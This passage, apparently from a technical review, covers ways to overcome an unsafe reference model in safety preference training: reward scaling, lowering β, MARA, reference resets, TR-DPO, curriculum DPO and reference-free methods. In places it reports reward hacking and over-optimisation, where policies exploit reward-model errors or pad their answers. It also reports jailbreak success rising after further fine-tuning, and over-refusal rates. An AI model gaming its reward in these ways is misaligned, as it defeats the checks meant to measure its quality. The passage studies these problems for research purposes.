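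Other experiments in the same paper gave the opposite result. A stronger model wrote new preferred answers to the prompts about violence, and Llama-3.1-8B was trained on them. With every training method except PPO, the safety score exceeded 95% on violence and 99% on cybercrime, a field missing from the new data. So when the training worked, its effect transferred almost completely. The original dataset may have worked badly because it labels the safer of two answers even when both are harmful.

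Answer quality also explains much of the most efficient result in Anthropic's study. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 30 million tokens of scenarios similar to the agentic tests, keeping only transcripts in which the model behaved well. The misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When the answers explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with about 85 million tokens of such data it fell to about 1%.

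They then matched that last result with 3 million tokens of quite different data, in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma and the model gives a considered reply in ordinary chat. Without the final step in preparing these data, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misalignment rate was 19%. So good answers to unrelated prompts reduced misalignment far more than mediocre answers to prompts that closely resembled the tests.

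### How much data is enough

Studies that vary the size of a safety dataset usually find that gains are rapid at first and then slow. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) varied the dataset size for models that take images as well as text.

| Preference examples | Average safety score | Average over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 87.90 | 4.06 |
| 5,000 | 91.35 | 5.01 |
| 20,000 | 95.85 | 8.86 |
| 50,000 | 96.40 | 7.21 |
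| Full dataset | 96.89 | 6.26 |

With twenty times as many examples, the model's safety score rose from 12.1 points below perfect to about 4 points below, but the model also refused more harmless requests. Beyond 20,000 examples, the score rose by only one more point. The remaining failures may involve kinds of prompt that the dataset lacks, so this plateau doesn't prove that the model is safe everywhere. If so, more data from the same source would not remove those failures.

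Adding a different kind of prompt is an alternative to adding more of the same. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) kept a fixed set of 10,000 safety examples and added up to 5,000 synthetic ones whose prompts combine several intentions. The share of harmless answers quickly passed 97% and stayed there, while helpfulness kept rising with the number of added examples. Because the new examples differed in kind from the old ones, the gain can't be attributed to their number.

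Guan and colleagues found that DPO-trained models became safer as the number of preference pairs grew, and that pairs filtered for a clear contrast between the safe and unsafe answers worked better than the original data. But after further fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the success rate of one jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training) against these models rose from 2.7% to 43.6%. An amount of safety data that is enough for preference training may therefore be too little if another training stage follows.

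Further training on the same material can also undo a good result. Karouzos and colleagues used SFT on the stronger model's answers to bring OLMo-3-7B's safety score on violence to 95.6%. Running DPO afterwards, on pairs built from those answers, lowered the score to 63.1%.

These results don't yield a general rule for how many examples correct a given skew. Kutasov and colleagues found that their advice data needed about 28 times fewer tokens than the test-like data for the same improvement. But that ratio comes from one model and one group of agentic tests, so a developer with another model couldn't use it to plan a budget. Dividing 190 million mid-training tokens by 164 examples would be no more useful, because the same 164 examples corrected the billion-token model almost as completely. This suggests that the volume of earlier text is a poor guide to the number of examples needed.

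The evidence is fairly encouraging for prompts that the new data cover. In the fictional task, a few thousand clear demonstrations almost erased the effect of contrary mid-training, at least without a KL penalty. For PPO or GRPO to make a similar correction, the model would also have to sample safe answers to those prompts. Results vary much more for prompts that the new data don't cover. One model followed undemonstrated charter rules no more often than chance would predict, while training on health conversations reduced cheating on code in another experiment. None of these experiments started from a model that ordinary specialist text had made unsafe, so it is hard to know where in that range such a model would fall.

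A developer can test how widely new safety data corrects a particular model by leaving some fields out of that data and testing on them. One series of training runs would use five fields and double the number of examples each time. Another would hold the total at 5,000 examples and spread them over five, ten and then twenty fields. The developer would measure F(ε), the share of prompts whose safe-answer probability is below ε, on the excluded fields, with and without tools. If F(ε) falls only in the second series, the developer should write examples for new fields instead of adding more for fields the model already handles.

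## Raising the reward gap or weakening the penalty

On prompts that the training data cover, a developer can try to overcome an unsafe reference model by making the reward favour safe answers more strongly or by lowering β. Multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing β by that constant.

### Reward scale and β

The optimum depends on the reward only through r/β. If every reward is multiplied by c, the objective becomes

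E[ c · r(x,y) ] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) = c · ( E[ r(x,y) ] − (β/c) · KL(π‖π_ref) )

The factor c outside the brackets doesn't change which policy maximises the objective, so doubling all rewards and halving β lead to the same policy. The value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

Suppose refusals of the password request score 0.5 higher than scripts, which corresponds to 62% of judges preferring the refusal. The odds rule then gives these safe rates at the optimum.

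| β | Factor applied to the odds | General reference (p = 0.5) | Specialised reference (p = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 | 92.4% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 99.3% | 12.9% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 95.7% |

Keeping β at 0.2 and raising the gap to 1 and then 2 would give the same second and third rows. Each halving of β squares the factor, so the specialised model gains much more from the second halving than the first. It reaches 99% at a β of about 0.043.

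The equivalence can fail in training with GRPO, which divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation and so cancels any common factor. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) report that a bonus in their own code that doubled the reward of every correct answer in a group had almost no effect on the updates. Halving β still weakens the penalty, provided that the penalty is in the loss and not in the standardised reward. Standardisation can also remove the effect of the gap's size. If a group of 16 has one refusal and 15 equally scored scripts, the standardised gap is about 4, whether the original gap was 0.05 or 5.

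DPO has no explicit reward to multiply. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that DPO's β equals the KL coefficient divided by the amount of noise in the judges' choices. Since the judges' agreement rate limits the reward gap that DPO can learn from the labels, lowering β is the simplest remaining adjustment.

But β also multiplies DPO's gradient, so at a fixed learning rate the policy can move less when β is very small. When Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with plain gradient descent, the final KL divergence per token was 0.54 nats at β = 0.01 and 0.83 at β = 0.002, but the policy hardly moved from the reference at the smallest values of β. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW hide part of this effect, and a higher learning rate can partly compensate for it.

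### Amplified errors

Lowering β amplifies the reward model's mistakes by the same factor as its correct judgements. Suppose it overrates one in every thousand password-copying scripts by 1 unit, so that these scripts score 0.5 above the refusals. The safe rates become:

| β | General reference | Specialised reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 91.4% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 86.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.05 | 4.3% | 0.005% |

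Weakening the penalty now makes both models less safe. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy concentrates on the highest-scoring answers, so weakening the penalty keeps improving safety only if those answers are safe.

Adding a bonus to safe answers avoids some of this damage. Suppose a separate classifier identifies refusals and adds 0.65 to their scores, which widens the gap to 1.15. At β = 0.1, the specialised model's safe rate is then 81%, even with the overrated scripts. The bonus puts every refusal above the scripts without enlarging the scoring errors among them. It can also be limited to safety prompts, whereas lowering β for the whole run weakens the penalty even on prompts where the reference is good. However, any script the classifier mistakes for a refusal gets the same bonus.

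### Evidence on over-optimisation

Researchers call the general problem reward over-optimisation: the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. The standard early study is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, took the place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised policies against those. The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. For reinforcement learning, it followed

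gold score = d · (a − b · ln d), where d = √KL

and a and b depend on the reward model. More preference data raised the gold scores and reduced the over-optimisation.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL coefficient. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty acted like stopping early. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the smaller reward model's score but not the gold score. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. If it holds, a developer who lowers β but stops at the same divergence loses little protection. Rare safe answers are still a difficulty, because making the specialised model 99% safe on the password prompt takes at least 6.78 nats of divergence, however the developer controls it.

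DPO also over-optimises, although it trains no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fitted GPT-4 win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve.

How far a policy can safely move depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. A budget much larger than ln M mostly lets the policy exploit errors. In the paper's experiments, a 70-billion-parameter model supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gain fitted √(ln M) with an R² of 0.992, although ln M fitted almost as well, with an R² of 0.990.

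Ten times as many comparisons therefore support about 2.3 more nats of divergence, the same amount that is added when the safe answer is ten times rarer. If the theory is taken literally, correcting the specialised reference would need about 460 times as many comparisons as correcting the general one. This estimate is probably too pessimistic. The theory covers picking the best of many answers with unrelated rewards, whereas a reward model might learn the single distinction of refusing to help steal passwords from modest data. The budget is also an average over prompts, so 6.78 nats on 1% of them adds only 0.07 nats. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted answers sampled from the reference instead of training a policy.

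Their theory does identify a danger for rare answers. If an answer never appears in the comparisons, the data contain no information about its reward, and the best estimate is the average. Pairs generated by the specialised reference for prompts like the password request would seldom include a refusal, so the reward model would have to judge refusals mainly by what it learned on other prompts. Adding a handful of refusals would probably improve its judgement of them very little, since the reward models that Gao and colleagues fine-tuned did only slightly better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

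Accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't show whether a reward model will remain reliable under a weaker penalty. Raychev and colleagues trained some language models to reason before judging stories and others to judge them directly. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a larger gold judge on human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, online DPO produced better policies when the preferences came from the direct judges. With one reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460, below the 542 that a policy trained with an untrained judge had reached by then. The gold judge is also a trained model, so these ratings don't measure human opinion directly.

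### Values of β in recent recipes

Recent recipes mostly use β values well below 0.1, or no penalty at all. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as typical for PPO and warns that lower values risk reward hacking, while higher values can keep the model stuck at its SFT behaviour. For DPO, *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* searched over 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, and Raychev and colleagues used 0.02 by default. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) adjusts β between 0.02 and 0.15 during GRPO, multiplying or dividing it by 1.5 when the KL divergence is more than 20% away from a target of 0.03. The GRPO runs in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* and the DAPO runs in *Sparse but Critical* (2026) have no KL penalty.

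At β = 0.02, the specialised reference needs a reward gap of only 0.23 for a 99% safe rate, which corresponds to 56% of judges preferring the refusal. At β = 0.01, 53% is enough. If a DPO run at these values leaves the model unsafe, the penalty is unlikely to be the main cause unless the preferences barely favour safety. Training may have stopped short of the optimum, or the data may have lacked refusals. A small β also amplifies reward errors. At β = 0.01, a mistaken gap of 0.115 in favour of scripts would multiply the odds against a safe answer by 99,000.

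Liu and colleagues tested how small β can be in DPO on general instruction following. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 scores and, for the Mistral model, the share of preference pairs that the trained policy ranked correctly.

| β | Mistral 7B score | Tülu 2 7B score | Mistral 7B ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 54.4% |
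| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate | 70.4% |

Ranking accuracy kept improving after the answers had become worse. A developer who lowers β until the reference's ranking errors disappear could end up with a model that writes poor answers even though it ranks refusals correctly. The best β also differed between the two models, so copying a value from another recipe is risky.

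Evidence from tasks with checkable answers is similarly mixed. Lee and colleagues summarise work in which weakening the penalty lets a model solve a wider range of problems given many attempts, but often leads to reward hacking or lower accuracy on a single attempt. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that improving the reward is the more direct remedy.

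### Equal rewards and MARA

Neither scaling the reward nor lowering β changes the proportions among equally rewarded answers, such as the nine-to-one ratio of curt to helpful refusals. However, a reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score. At β = 0.01, a difference of 0.022 offsets a nine-to-one ratio, so small and possibly meaningless differences in score could decide which kind of refusal becomes common.

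GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward to correct the ratio deliberately. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), works as follows:

1. Choose a threshold above which an answer counts as good.
2. Among the sampled answers above the threshold, pick the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z.
3. Replace the reward of every good answer y with r(z) + β · ln[ π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) ].
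4. Leave all other rewards unchanged, and train as usual.

The added term cancels the difference in reference probability, so all good answers have the same probability at the optimum. If we treat each kind of refusal as a single answer, the curt refusal is the anchor and the helpful one receives a bonus of β · ln 9, or 0.22 at β = 0.1, which makes the two equally common. For good answers, the method is equivalent to computing the KL penalty with the anchor's reference probability instead of their own.

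MARA does much less for the balance between safe and unsafe answers, because its anchor is the most common good answer, which is rare here. With a reward gap of 0.5 and β = 0.1, it raises the specialised model's safe rate only from 12.9% to 21%. Anchoring refusals to the probability of the scripts instead would give curt refusals a bonus of 0.70 and raise the safe rate above 99%, but GX-Chen and colleagues don't test this variant. Either version can reward a refusal only if the model samples one.

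The MARA experiments tested variety and quality. When the task was to produce 1 or 2 at random, many MARA runs gave both numbers about equally often, unlike runs with ordinary training. Another experiment used a learned reward model to train Qwen3-1.7B on conversations, then tested it on creative questions and scored the answers with a different reward model.

| Method | Score from the other reward model | Distinct kinds of answer |
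|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO, a related method | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, standard KL | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the scores and 0.25 for the counts, so the advantage of the standard-KL version over GRPO is within the noise. The forward-KL version shows a clearer gain. A third measure, the variety of meaning in the answers, didn't improve over GRPO.

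In a drug-design task with a budget of 10,000 reward evaluations, MARA found an average of 6,834 high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for the usual algorithm. On a harder version of the task, it found 5,635, compared with 5,433. But the benefit depends on tuning, since at another setting of the same algorithm, MARA found fewer molecules on the harder task (5,353, compared with 5,544 without it).

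### The threshold for a safe answer

The threshold is easy to set when a program can check the answer, but much harder for safety. A script that comes with a warning might score only slightly below a clumsy refusal. If the threshold is low enough to include the clumsy refusal, errors in the reward model will let some scripts through. MARA then trains the model to make all accepted answers equally likely, regardless of their scores. Rarer answers get larger bonuses, so a strange script that the reward model wrongly accepts could gain more than an ordinary refusal.

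For tasks without a known range of rewards, GX-Chen and colleagues set the threshold at an upper percentile of the scores in a batch. Setting a separate threshold this way for the password request would be dangerous because, if every sampled answer were a script, the best scripts would count as good. A fixed threshold or a separate safety classifier would reduce this risk.

Another problem is that the method favours longer refusals, because it compares the probabilities of whole texts. If the reference gives each token a probability of 0.7, a particular 120-token refusal is 28.5 nats less likely than a particular 40-token one. At β = 0.1, its bonus would be 2.85, several times the reward gap between safe and unsafe answers. Applying the bonus to categories of refusal would avoid this, but a developer would then have to define the categories and estimate their probabilities.

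For these reasons, MARA seems better suited to varying answers that have already passed a reliable safety check than to deciding which answers are safe. It could, for example, make helpful refusals more common in a model that already refuses.

### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a different correction, first released in January 2026. Inverse probability scaling divides each reward by the current probability of its outcome. Without a KL penalty, the policy settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward:

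π(i) = r(i) / Σ_k r(k)

Unlike MARA, which compensates for low probability under the frozen reference, inverse probability scaling compensates for low probability under the current policy. It therefore counters the feedback that made curt refusals outnumber helpful ones by 2,500 to one in unpenalised training. The KL-regularised optimum keeps that ratio at nine to one, so Sinha and colleagues go too far in describing such collapse as inevitable when training maximises expected reward, with or without KL regularisation.

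The GRPO version estimates each outcome's probability from its frequency in the group. Sinha and colleagues tested it on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems have many valid solutions that a program can list. The share of valid solutions recovered rose from 16% to 44% on causal graphs, from 32% to 90% on three-dimensional reconstruction and from 9.5% to 61% on Boolean programs. These gains are much larger than MARA's, although the tasks differ. The method was also sensitive to its settings. Across 15 combinations of group size and scaling cap, the share recovered on causal graphs ranged from less than 18% to the reported 44%.

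Probabilities proportional to reward are a poor target for safety. Suppose a curt refusal and a helpful refusal each score 1 and a script scores 0.5. The policy would then supply the script 20% of the time. If there were instead ten kinds of script, each scoring only 0.1, they would together take a third of the probability. The formula also needs a meaningful zero, which a Bradley–Terry reward lacks. Before using the method for safety, a developer would have to set the reward of every unsafe answer to exactly zero.

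Even then, the GRPO version would barely make a rare refusal more common. If a group has one refusal and 15 scripts with zero reward, dividing by frequency enlarges the refusal's reward, but standardisation cancels the change. The frequency correction matters only when a group contains at least two kinds of rewarded answer. Sinha and colleagues warn that greater diversity can preserve undesirable behaviour if the reward doesn't penalise it enough, and they recommend combining the method with constraints on harmful answers.

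## Replacing, updating or repairing the reference policy

Scaling the reward or lowering β leaves the reference policy unchanged. Developers can also change the reference by updating it during training, mixing it with another model, picking a different checkpoint or dropping it from the loss. Or they can retrain the specialised model before freezing it, which also changes the starting weights.

### Repeated resets and a smaller β

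Suppose a developer trains to the optimum, copies the trained policy into the reference, and trains again with the same reward and the same β. The first round multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), up to a constant. The second round does the same, starting from the first round's result. After k rounds,

π_k(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( k · r(x,y) / β )

which is the optimum of a single run with β/k. For the password request, with β = 0.1 and a reward gap of 0.46, the specialised model's safe rate goes from 0.1% to 9%, then 91%, then 99.9%. The KL divergences of the three rounds add up to only 2.3 nats, because each round measures drift from the previous round's policy. The final policy is 6.9 nats from the original reference.

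Resets therefore have the same weaknesses as a small β. Each round multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded answers by the same factor, so if the model gives nine curt refusals for every helpful answer and both are rewarded equally, the ratio stays nine to one. Resets also amplify the effect of reward errors. In the earlier example with one overrated script in a thousand, four full rounds at β = 0.2 would reduce the specialised model's safe rate to 0.005%, as would a single run at β = 0.05.

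When a training round misses the optimum, as real ones do, resetting the reference to the current policy can be worse than using a small β with a fixed reference. Suppose sampling noise pushes the ratio of curt to helpful refusals from nine to one to twenty to one. A fixed reference keeps pulling the ratio back towards nine to one. After a reset, twenty to one is the new baseline, and the KL term penalises any move back.

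Resetting the reference to the current policy has a specific advantage in DPO: it returns each pair's relative margin to zero and its gradient weight to 0.5. For a pair with a reference margin of −20, 80% agreement and β = 0.1, the ideal policy margin is −6.1 after one round and +7.7 after two, so the second round reverses the ranking.

Resetting the reference doesn't itself produce safe answers, though. If the policy never samples a refusal in the first round, the new reference is as unlikely to refuse as the old one. If the first round does succeed, collecting new preference data takes far fewer samples. When 9% of answers are safe, 16% of sampled pairs contain one refusal and one script, compared with 0.2% at the start.

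### ProRL and TR-DPO

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that training on tasks with checkable answers tends to stall after a few hundred steps, because the accumulated divergence from a fixed reference comes to dominate the objective. Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL) periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and clears the optimiser's state.

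*Scaling Up RL*, a closely related NVIDIA report, describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in eight consecutive runs with β = 0.0001, resetting the reference when validation scores fell or levelled off. When the developers extended the first run without a reset, scores on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset, with the other settings unchanged, validation scores kept improving.

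The whole recipe raised average scores by 14.7% on mathematics and 13.9% on coding. It is unclear how much of this gain came from resetting the reference policy, because later resets coincided with changes to the data, the reward or the number of samples, and every reset also cleared the optimiser state. Programs checked the answers, which limits the harm from changing the reference policy, but a learned safety reward offers less protection.

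For preference pairs, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) propose TR-DPO ("trust region" DPO) in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*. The hard version copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. The soft version blends a share α of the policy's weights into the reference after every step. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B after SFT, with α = 0.8 and τ = 32. Both tests measure general helpfulness.

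| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2% | 15.9% |
| TR-DPO, soft updates | 27.3% | 21.3% |
| TR-DPO, hard updates | 27.7% | 20.2% |

The gains were smaller for a model that was already instruction-tuned, and with that model hard updates scored no better than DPO on Arena-Hard. The update interval also matters. For a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on dialogue, updating every 512 steps beat DPO in 41.8% of comparisons and lost in 34.2%. Updating every 64 steps won only 29.6% and lost 51.0%. On Llama, training became unstable with α = 0.9 or an interval below 16 steps.

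Gorbatovski and colleagues found that lowering β did not do the same job as resets, though in theory it should. They compared DPO at β = 0.01 with TR-DPO at β = 0.03, settings at which both ended equally far from the SFT model in KL divergence. GPT-4 rated TR-DPO's answers higher on 150 provocative prompts, using criteria that included harmlessness. TR-DPO also left both the preferred and the rejected answers more probable than DPO did, so less probability had moved to text outside the pairs.

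The two findings are compatible because the equivalence holds only for rounds that reach the optimum. The Llama run had about 480 steps and 14 resets, so each round lasted about 32 steps and surely stopped well short of the optimum. Resets seem to help by changing the path of training, which is a reason to try them. But none of these models started from an over-specialised reference, so the results don't show how well resets recover rare refusals.

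### Staged-Competence

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) ran the most relevant safety test in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. They started from "abliterated" versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B, with their built-in safety guardrails removed. These models gave harmful answers to 73% to 94% of the requests in three safety benchmarks.

Their method, Staged-Competence, works as follows:

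1. The unaligned model answers every prompt. A pair counts as easy if that answer resembles the safe answer more than the unsafe one, and hard if the reverse is true.
2. The developer sorts the pairs from easy to hard and divides them into three equal buckets.
3. DPO trains on one bucket at a time, drawing first on its easiest pairs and gradually admitting the harder ones.
4. Between buckets, the trained policy becomes the new reference.

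The comparison methods each leave out part of this. The table gives the average harmful response rate across the three models and three benchmarks.

| Method | Order of the pairs | Reference | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Random | Fixed | 23.5% |
| Sequential | Easy to hard | Fixed | 19.3% |
| Sqrt-Competence | Gradually growing pool | Fixed | 13.9% |
| Curri-DPO | Three buckets, random within each | Reset twice | 19.1% |
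| Staged-Competence | Three buckets, growing pool within each | Reset twice | 9.9% |

Most of the improvement came without resetting the reference policy. Sqrt-Competence kept the original reference and achieved 9.7 of the 13.6 points by which Staged-Competence beat standard DPO. The other 3.9 points came from adding buckets and resets together, so the resets alone may account for less than that.

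The k-round formula doesn't apply here because each pair belongs to one bucket and is used in only one round. The resets can affect training only through what carries over between prompts. Suppose training on the first bucket has already moved a pair in the second bucket 10 nats in the right direction. At the experiments' β of 0.1, a fixed reference gives that pair an initial weight of 0.27, while a reset restores the weight to 0.5. After a reset, training therefore pushes the pair further than standard DPO would. This fits the finding that the final margins between safe and unsafe answers were about 2.5 times as large as under standard DPO.

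Staged-Competence also needed less data than standard DPO. On every safety benchmark, for both Llama and Qwen, it matched or beat standard DPO trained on all the pairs while using 75% of them. With half the pairs, it still did better on Llama but did worse on Qwen. On a corpus about four times as large, half the data was enough to beat standard DPO. The gains were largest on topics with little training data. Malware and cyberattacks made up 2.1% of the training prompts, and the harmful response rate on those topics fell from 24.2% to 3.8%. Refusals of harmless requests stayed close to zero.

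Kumar and colleagues cleaned the labels first, keeping only pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one. In one widely used safety dataset, 82.2% of the preferred answers were unsafe, and resets would have reinforced those errors. The abliterated models are also an imperfect substitute for over-specialised ones, because they could refuse before abliteration and still answered safely in 6% to 27% of cases, far more than one in a thousand.

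### A reference that moves part of the way

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* proposes a compromise between a fixed reference and a full reset, called dual-regularized advantage regression (DAR). Its objective contains two KL penalties, one towards the initial model π₀, with weight α, and one towards the current policy π_t, with weight 1 − α. The optimum of each step is

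π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^α · π_t(y|x)^(1−α) · exp( A(x,y) / β )

where A is the advantage, the answer's reward minus the average reward for that prompt.

Repeating this step exactly, with a fixed reward, leads to a simple limit. Write L₀ for the initial log-odds of a safe answer. Each step gives L_{t+1} = αL₀ + (1 − α)L_t + Δ/β, and the sequence settles at

L = L₀ + Δ / (αβ)

DAR ends at the ordinary optimum with β replaced by αβ. With α = 0.5, β = 0.1 and a gap of 0.46, the specialised model reaches a 91% safe rate, the same as after two full rounds with resets. The ratio of refusals again stays at nine to one. Unlike a full reset, DAR keeps pulling the policy back towards π₀, so a ratio that has overshot to twenty to one can fall back towards nine to one.

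In practice, DAR replaces policy gradients with weighted SFT. The policy samples answers, and training raises the probability of each one according to its weight. The developers capped the weights at 20 in their preferred setting. At β = 0.05, one of the values they tested, a standardised advantage of 0.15 already reaches that cap, so the policy is likely to change less in real runs than the formula suggests.

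DAR did much better than GRPO on summarisation, beating the initial model's answers 98.3% of the time, compared with 83.0% for GRPO. On harmless dialogue, the rates were 85.8% and 85.5%, a difference within the noise. The harmlessness gap was also small with a second set of models and judges, at 1.7 points. When the developers removed the initial model from the objective by setting α to 0, the policy exploited the reward by writing needlessly long answers, 8% of which never ended properly. Some regularisation towards the initial model therefore seems worth keeping, even if that model is skewed.

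### Mixing two references

DAR's optimum is a special case of a result for several references. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, solve the objective

E[ r(x,y) ] − β · Σ_i w_i · KL(π‖π_i)

where the weights w_i add up to 1. The key step is that the weighted sum of the terms ln(π/π_i) equals ln π minus the logarithm of the product of the π_i^(w_i). The optimum is therefore the usual one, with a geometric mix as the reference:

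π*(y|x) ∝ Π_i π_i(y|x)^(w_i) · exp( r(x,y) / β )

With forward KL penalties, the effective reference is instead the arithmetic mix, Σ_i w_i · π_i(y|x).

The geometric and arithmetic mixes differ greatly when one model rarely refuses. If "safe" and "unsafe" are treated as two single answers and the general and specialised references have equal weight, the geometric mix averages their log-odds and gives the safe answer a probability of 0.03. The arithmetic mix averages their probabilities and gives it 0.25. Under the standard penalty with β = 0.1, reaching a 99% safe rate requires a reward gap of 0.80 from the geometric mix, 0.57 from the arithmetic mix and 1.15 from the specialised reference alone. An earlier approximation that the paper replaces uses a harmonic mean, which would give the safe answer a probability of only 0.003.

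The geometric mix does worse still when the two models word their refusals differently, because an answer keeps much probability in the mix only if it has reasonable probability under both models. Aminian and colleagues note that, when some probabilities are zero, the geometric mix covers only answers that every reference can give, while the arithmetic mix covers answers that any of them can give. If the overlap coefficient is 0.9 for the two models' scripts but 0.1 for their refusals, the p of the geometric mix falls from 0.03 to about 0.004.

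Mixing also changes the proportions among equally rewarded answers, which resets can't do. If the general model gives curt and helpful refusals equally often, the geometric mix turns the specialised model's nine-to-one ratio into three to one. The arithmetic mix makes the ratio almost even, because nearly all the refusals in that mix come from the general model.

A developer who wants the arithmetic mix can average the two models' probabilities for each whole answer and use the result as a single reference under the standard penalty. This avoids the forward KL penalty, which needs a gap of about 7.5 to reach 99% from p = 0.25. Sampling from the mix is also easy, since a coin toss can determine which model writes each answer. The paper offers proofs but no experiments, so whether the advantage holds in safety training is an open question.

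### Choosing a different checkpoint

The simplest replacement is another checkpoint from the same SFT run. Developers commonly choose the one with the lowest validation loss. *Select Before Use* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this often gives a poor result, because SFT rewards imitation while preference training depends on telling good answers from bad ones. The paper's measure, RewardRank, is computed before any preference training and estimates how well a checkpoint already matches the preferences. Choosing by RewardRank raised the length-adjusted win rate by up to 67.6% in relative terms on one popular recipe.

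The chosen checkpoint is both the anchor and the starting point, so the gain can't be credited to the anchor alone, and win rate doesn't measure safety. A developer could still easily apply the idea to safety by comparing F(ε) across SFT checkpoints and starting from the one with the fewest prompts on which safe answers are rare. That would help only if some checkpoint is clearly safer than the rest, which is unlikely if the skew predates SFT.

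A bolder choice is to take the checkpoint from before the specialising mid-training, give it the same SFT, and use it as the reference while training the specialised model. The idea is similar to aligning a model before distilling it. On the password request, the gap needed for 99% safety would fall from 1.15 to 0.46. The two models share an architecture, a vocabulary and most of their training, so the mismatch that caused problems with Liu and colleagues' outside references should be smaller.

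However, the same penalty now pulls the specialised model's coding answers towards those of a weaker coding model. How much skill is lost depends on the reward. If the reward ignored whether code worked, the optimal policy for Singhal and colleagues' coding model would score 60.7% on SWE-bench Verified, as it did without mid-training, instead of 64.5%. On a task with those average success rates, a reward about 0.02 higher for working code would offset the loss at β = 0.1. The skills most at risk are therefore those that the training prompts call for but the reward model barely scores, such as knowledge of an unusual library.

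The objective is a sum over prompts, so the developer could use different reference models for different prompts, such as the general model for safety prompts and the specialised model for coding prompts. Because the policy uses the same weights for all prompts, training on one kind would still have some effect on its behaviour on the other. The developer would also have to decide which prompts count as safety prompts.

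### Removing the reference

Some preference methods use no reference at all. SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers:

−ln σ( s · [ ln π(y⁺|x)/|y⁺| − ln π(y⁻|x)/|y⁻| ] − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens, s is a scale factor and γ is a margin by which the preferred answer has to lead. ORPO, which Hong, Lee and Thorne published the same year, adds a penalty based on the odds of the two answers to the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred one. (HyPO is a halfway version that drops the reference only on pairs it misranks.)

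SimPO's length correction helps with the earlier pair of a 40-token refusal and a 300-token script. DPO's reference margin of +46 for that pair was misleading. The refusal has a log-probability of −0.53 per token and the script −0.22, so SimPO treats the pair as misranked. With s = 2.5 and γ = 1, its initial gradient weight is 0.85, compared with 0.5 under DPO.

The average can also be misleading. If training raised the probability of the refusal's later tokens from 0.7 to 0.95 while the model still began a refusal only once in a thousand attempts, the two averages would be equal. This outcome is unlikely because the gradient is larger for a rare first token than for a common later one, but the loss alone doesn't rule it out.

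Without a reference term, training no longer penalises the policy for moving away from a frozen model that favours scripts, but the policy's starting weights still matter. SimPO normally starts from the SFT checkpoint, so training must still shift the same skewed model in a limited number of steps. ORPO can replace the separate SFT stage, and then starts directly from the mid-trained model. However, its SFT term strongly raises the probability of rare refusals, as training on demonstrations does.

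The experiments with DAR compared SimPO with offline DPO on Qwen2-7B. SimPO's answers beat the starting model's on helpfulness 86.5% of the time, compared with 81.3% for DPO's. On harmlessness, SimPO's answers won only 68.3% of the time, compared with 77.9% for DPO's. This is some evidence that removing the reference doesn't make safety training easier, though it comes from one model and one dataset. Liu and colleagues' reference-free model was also a worse assistant.

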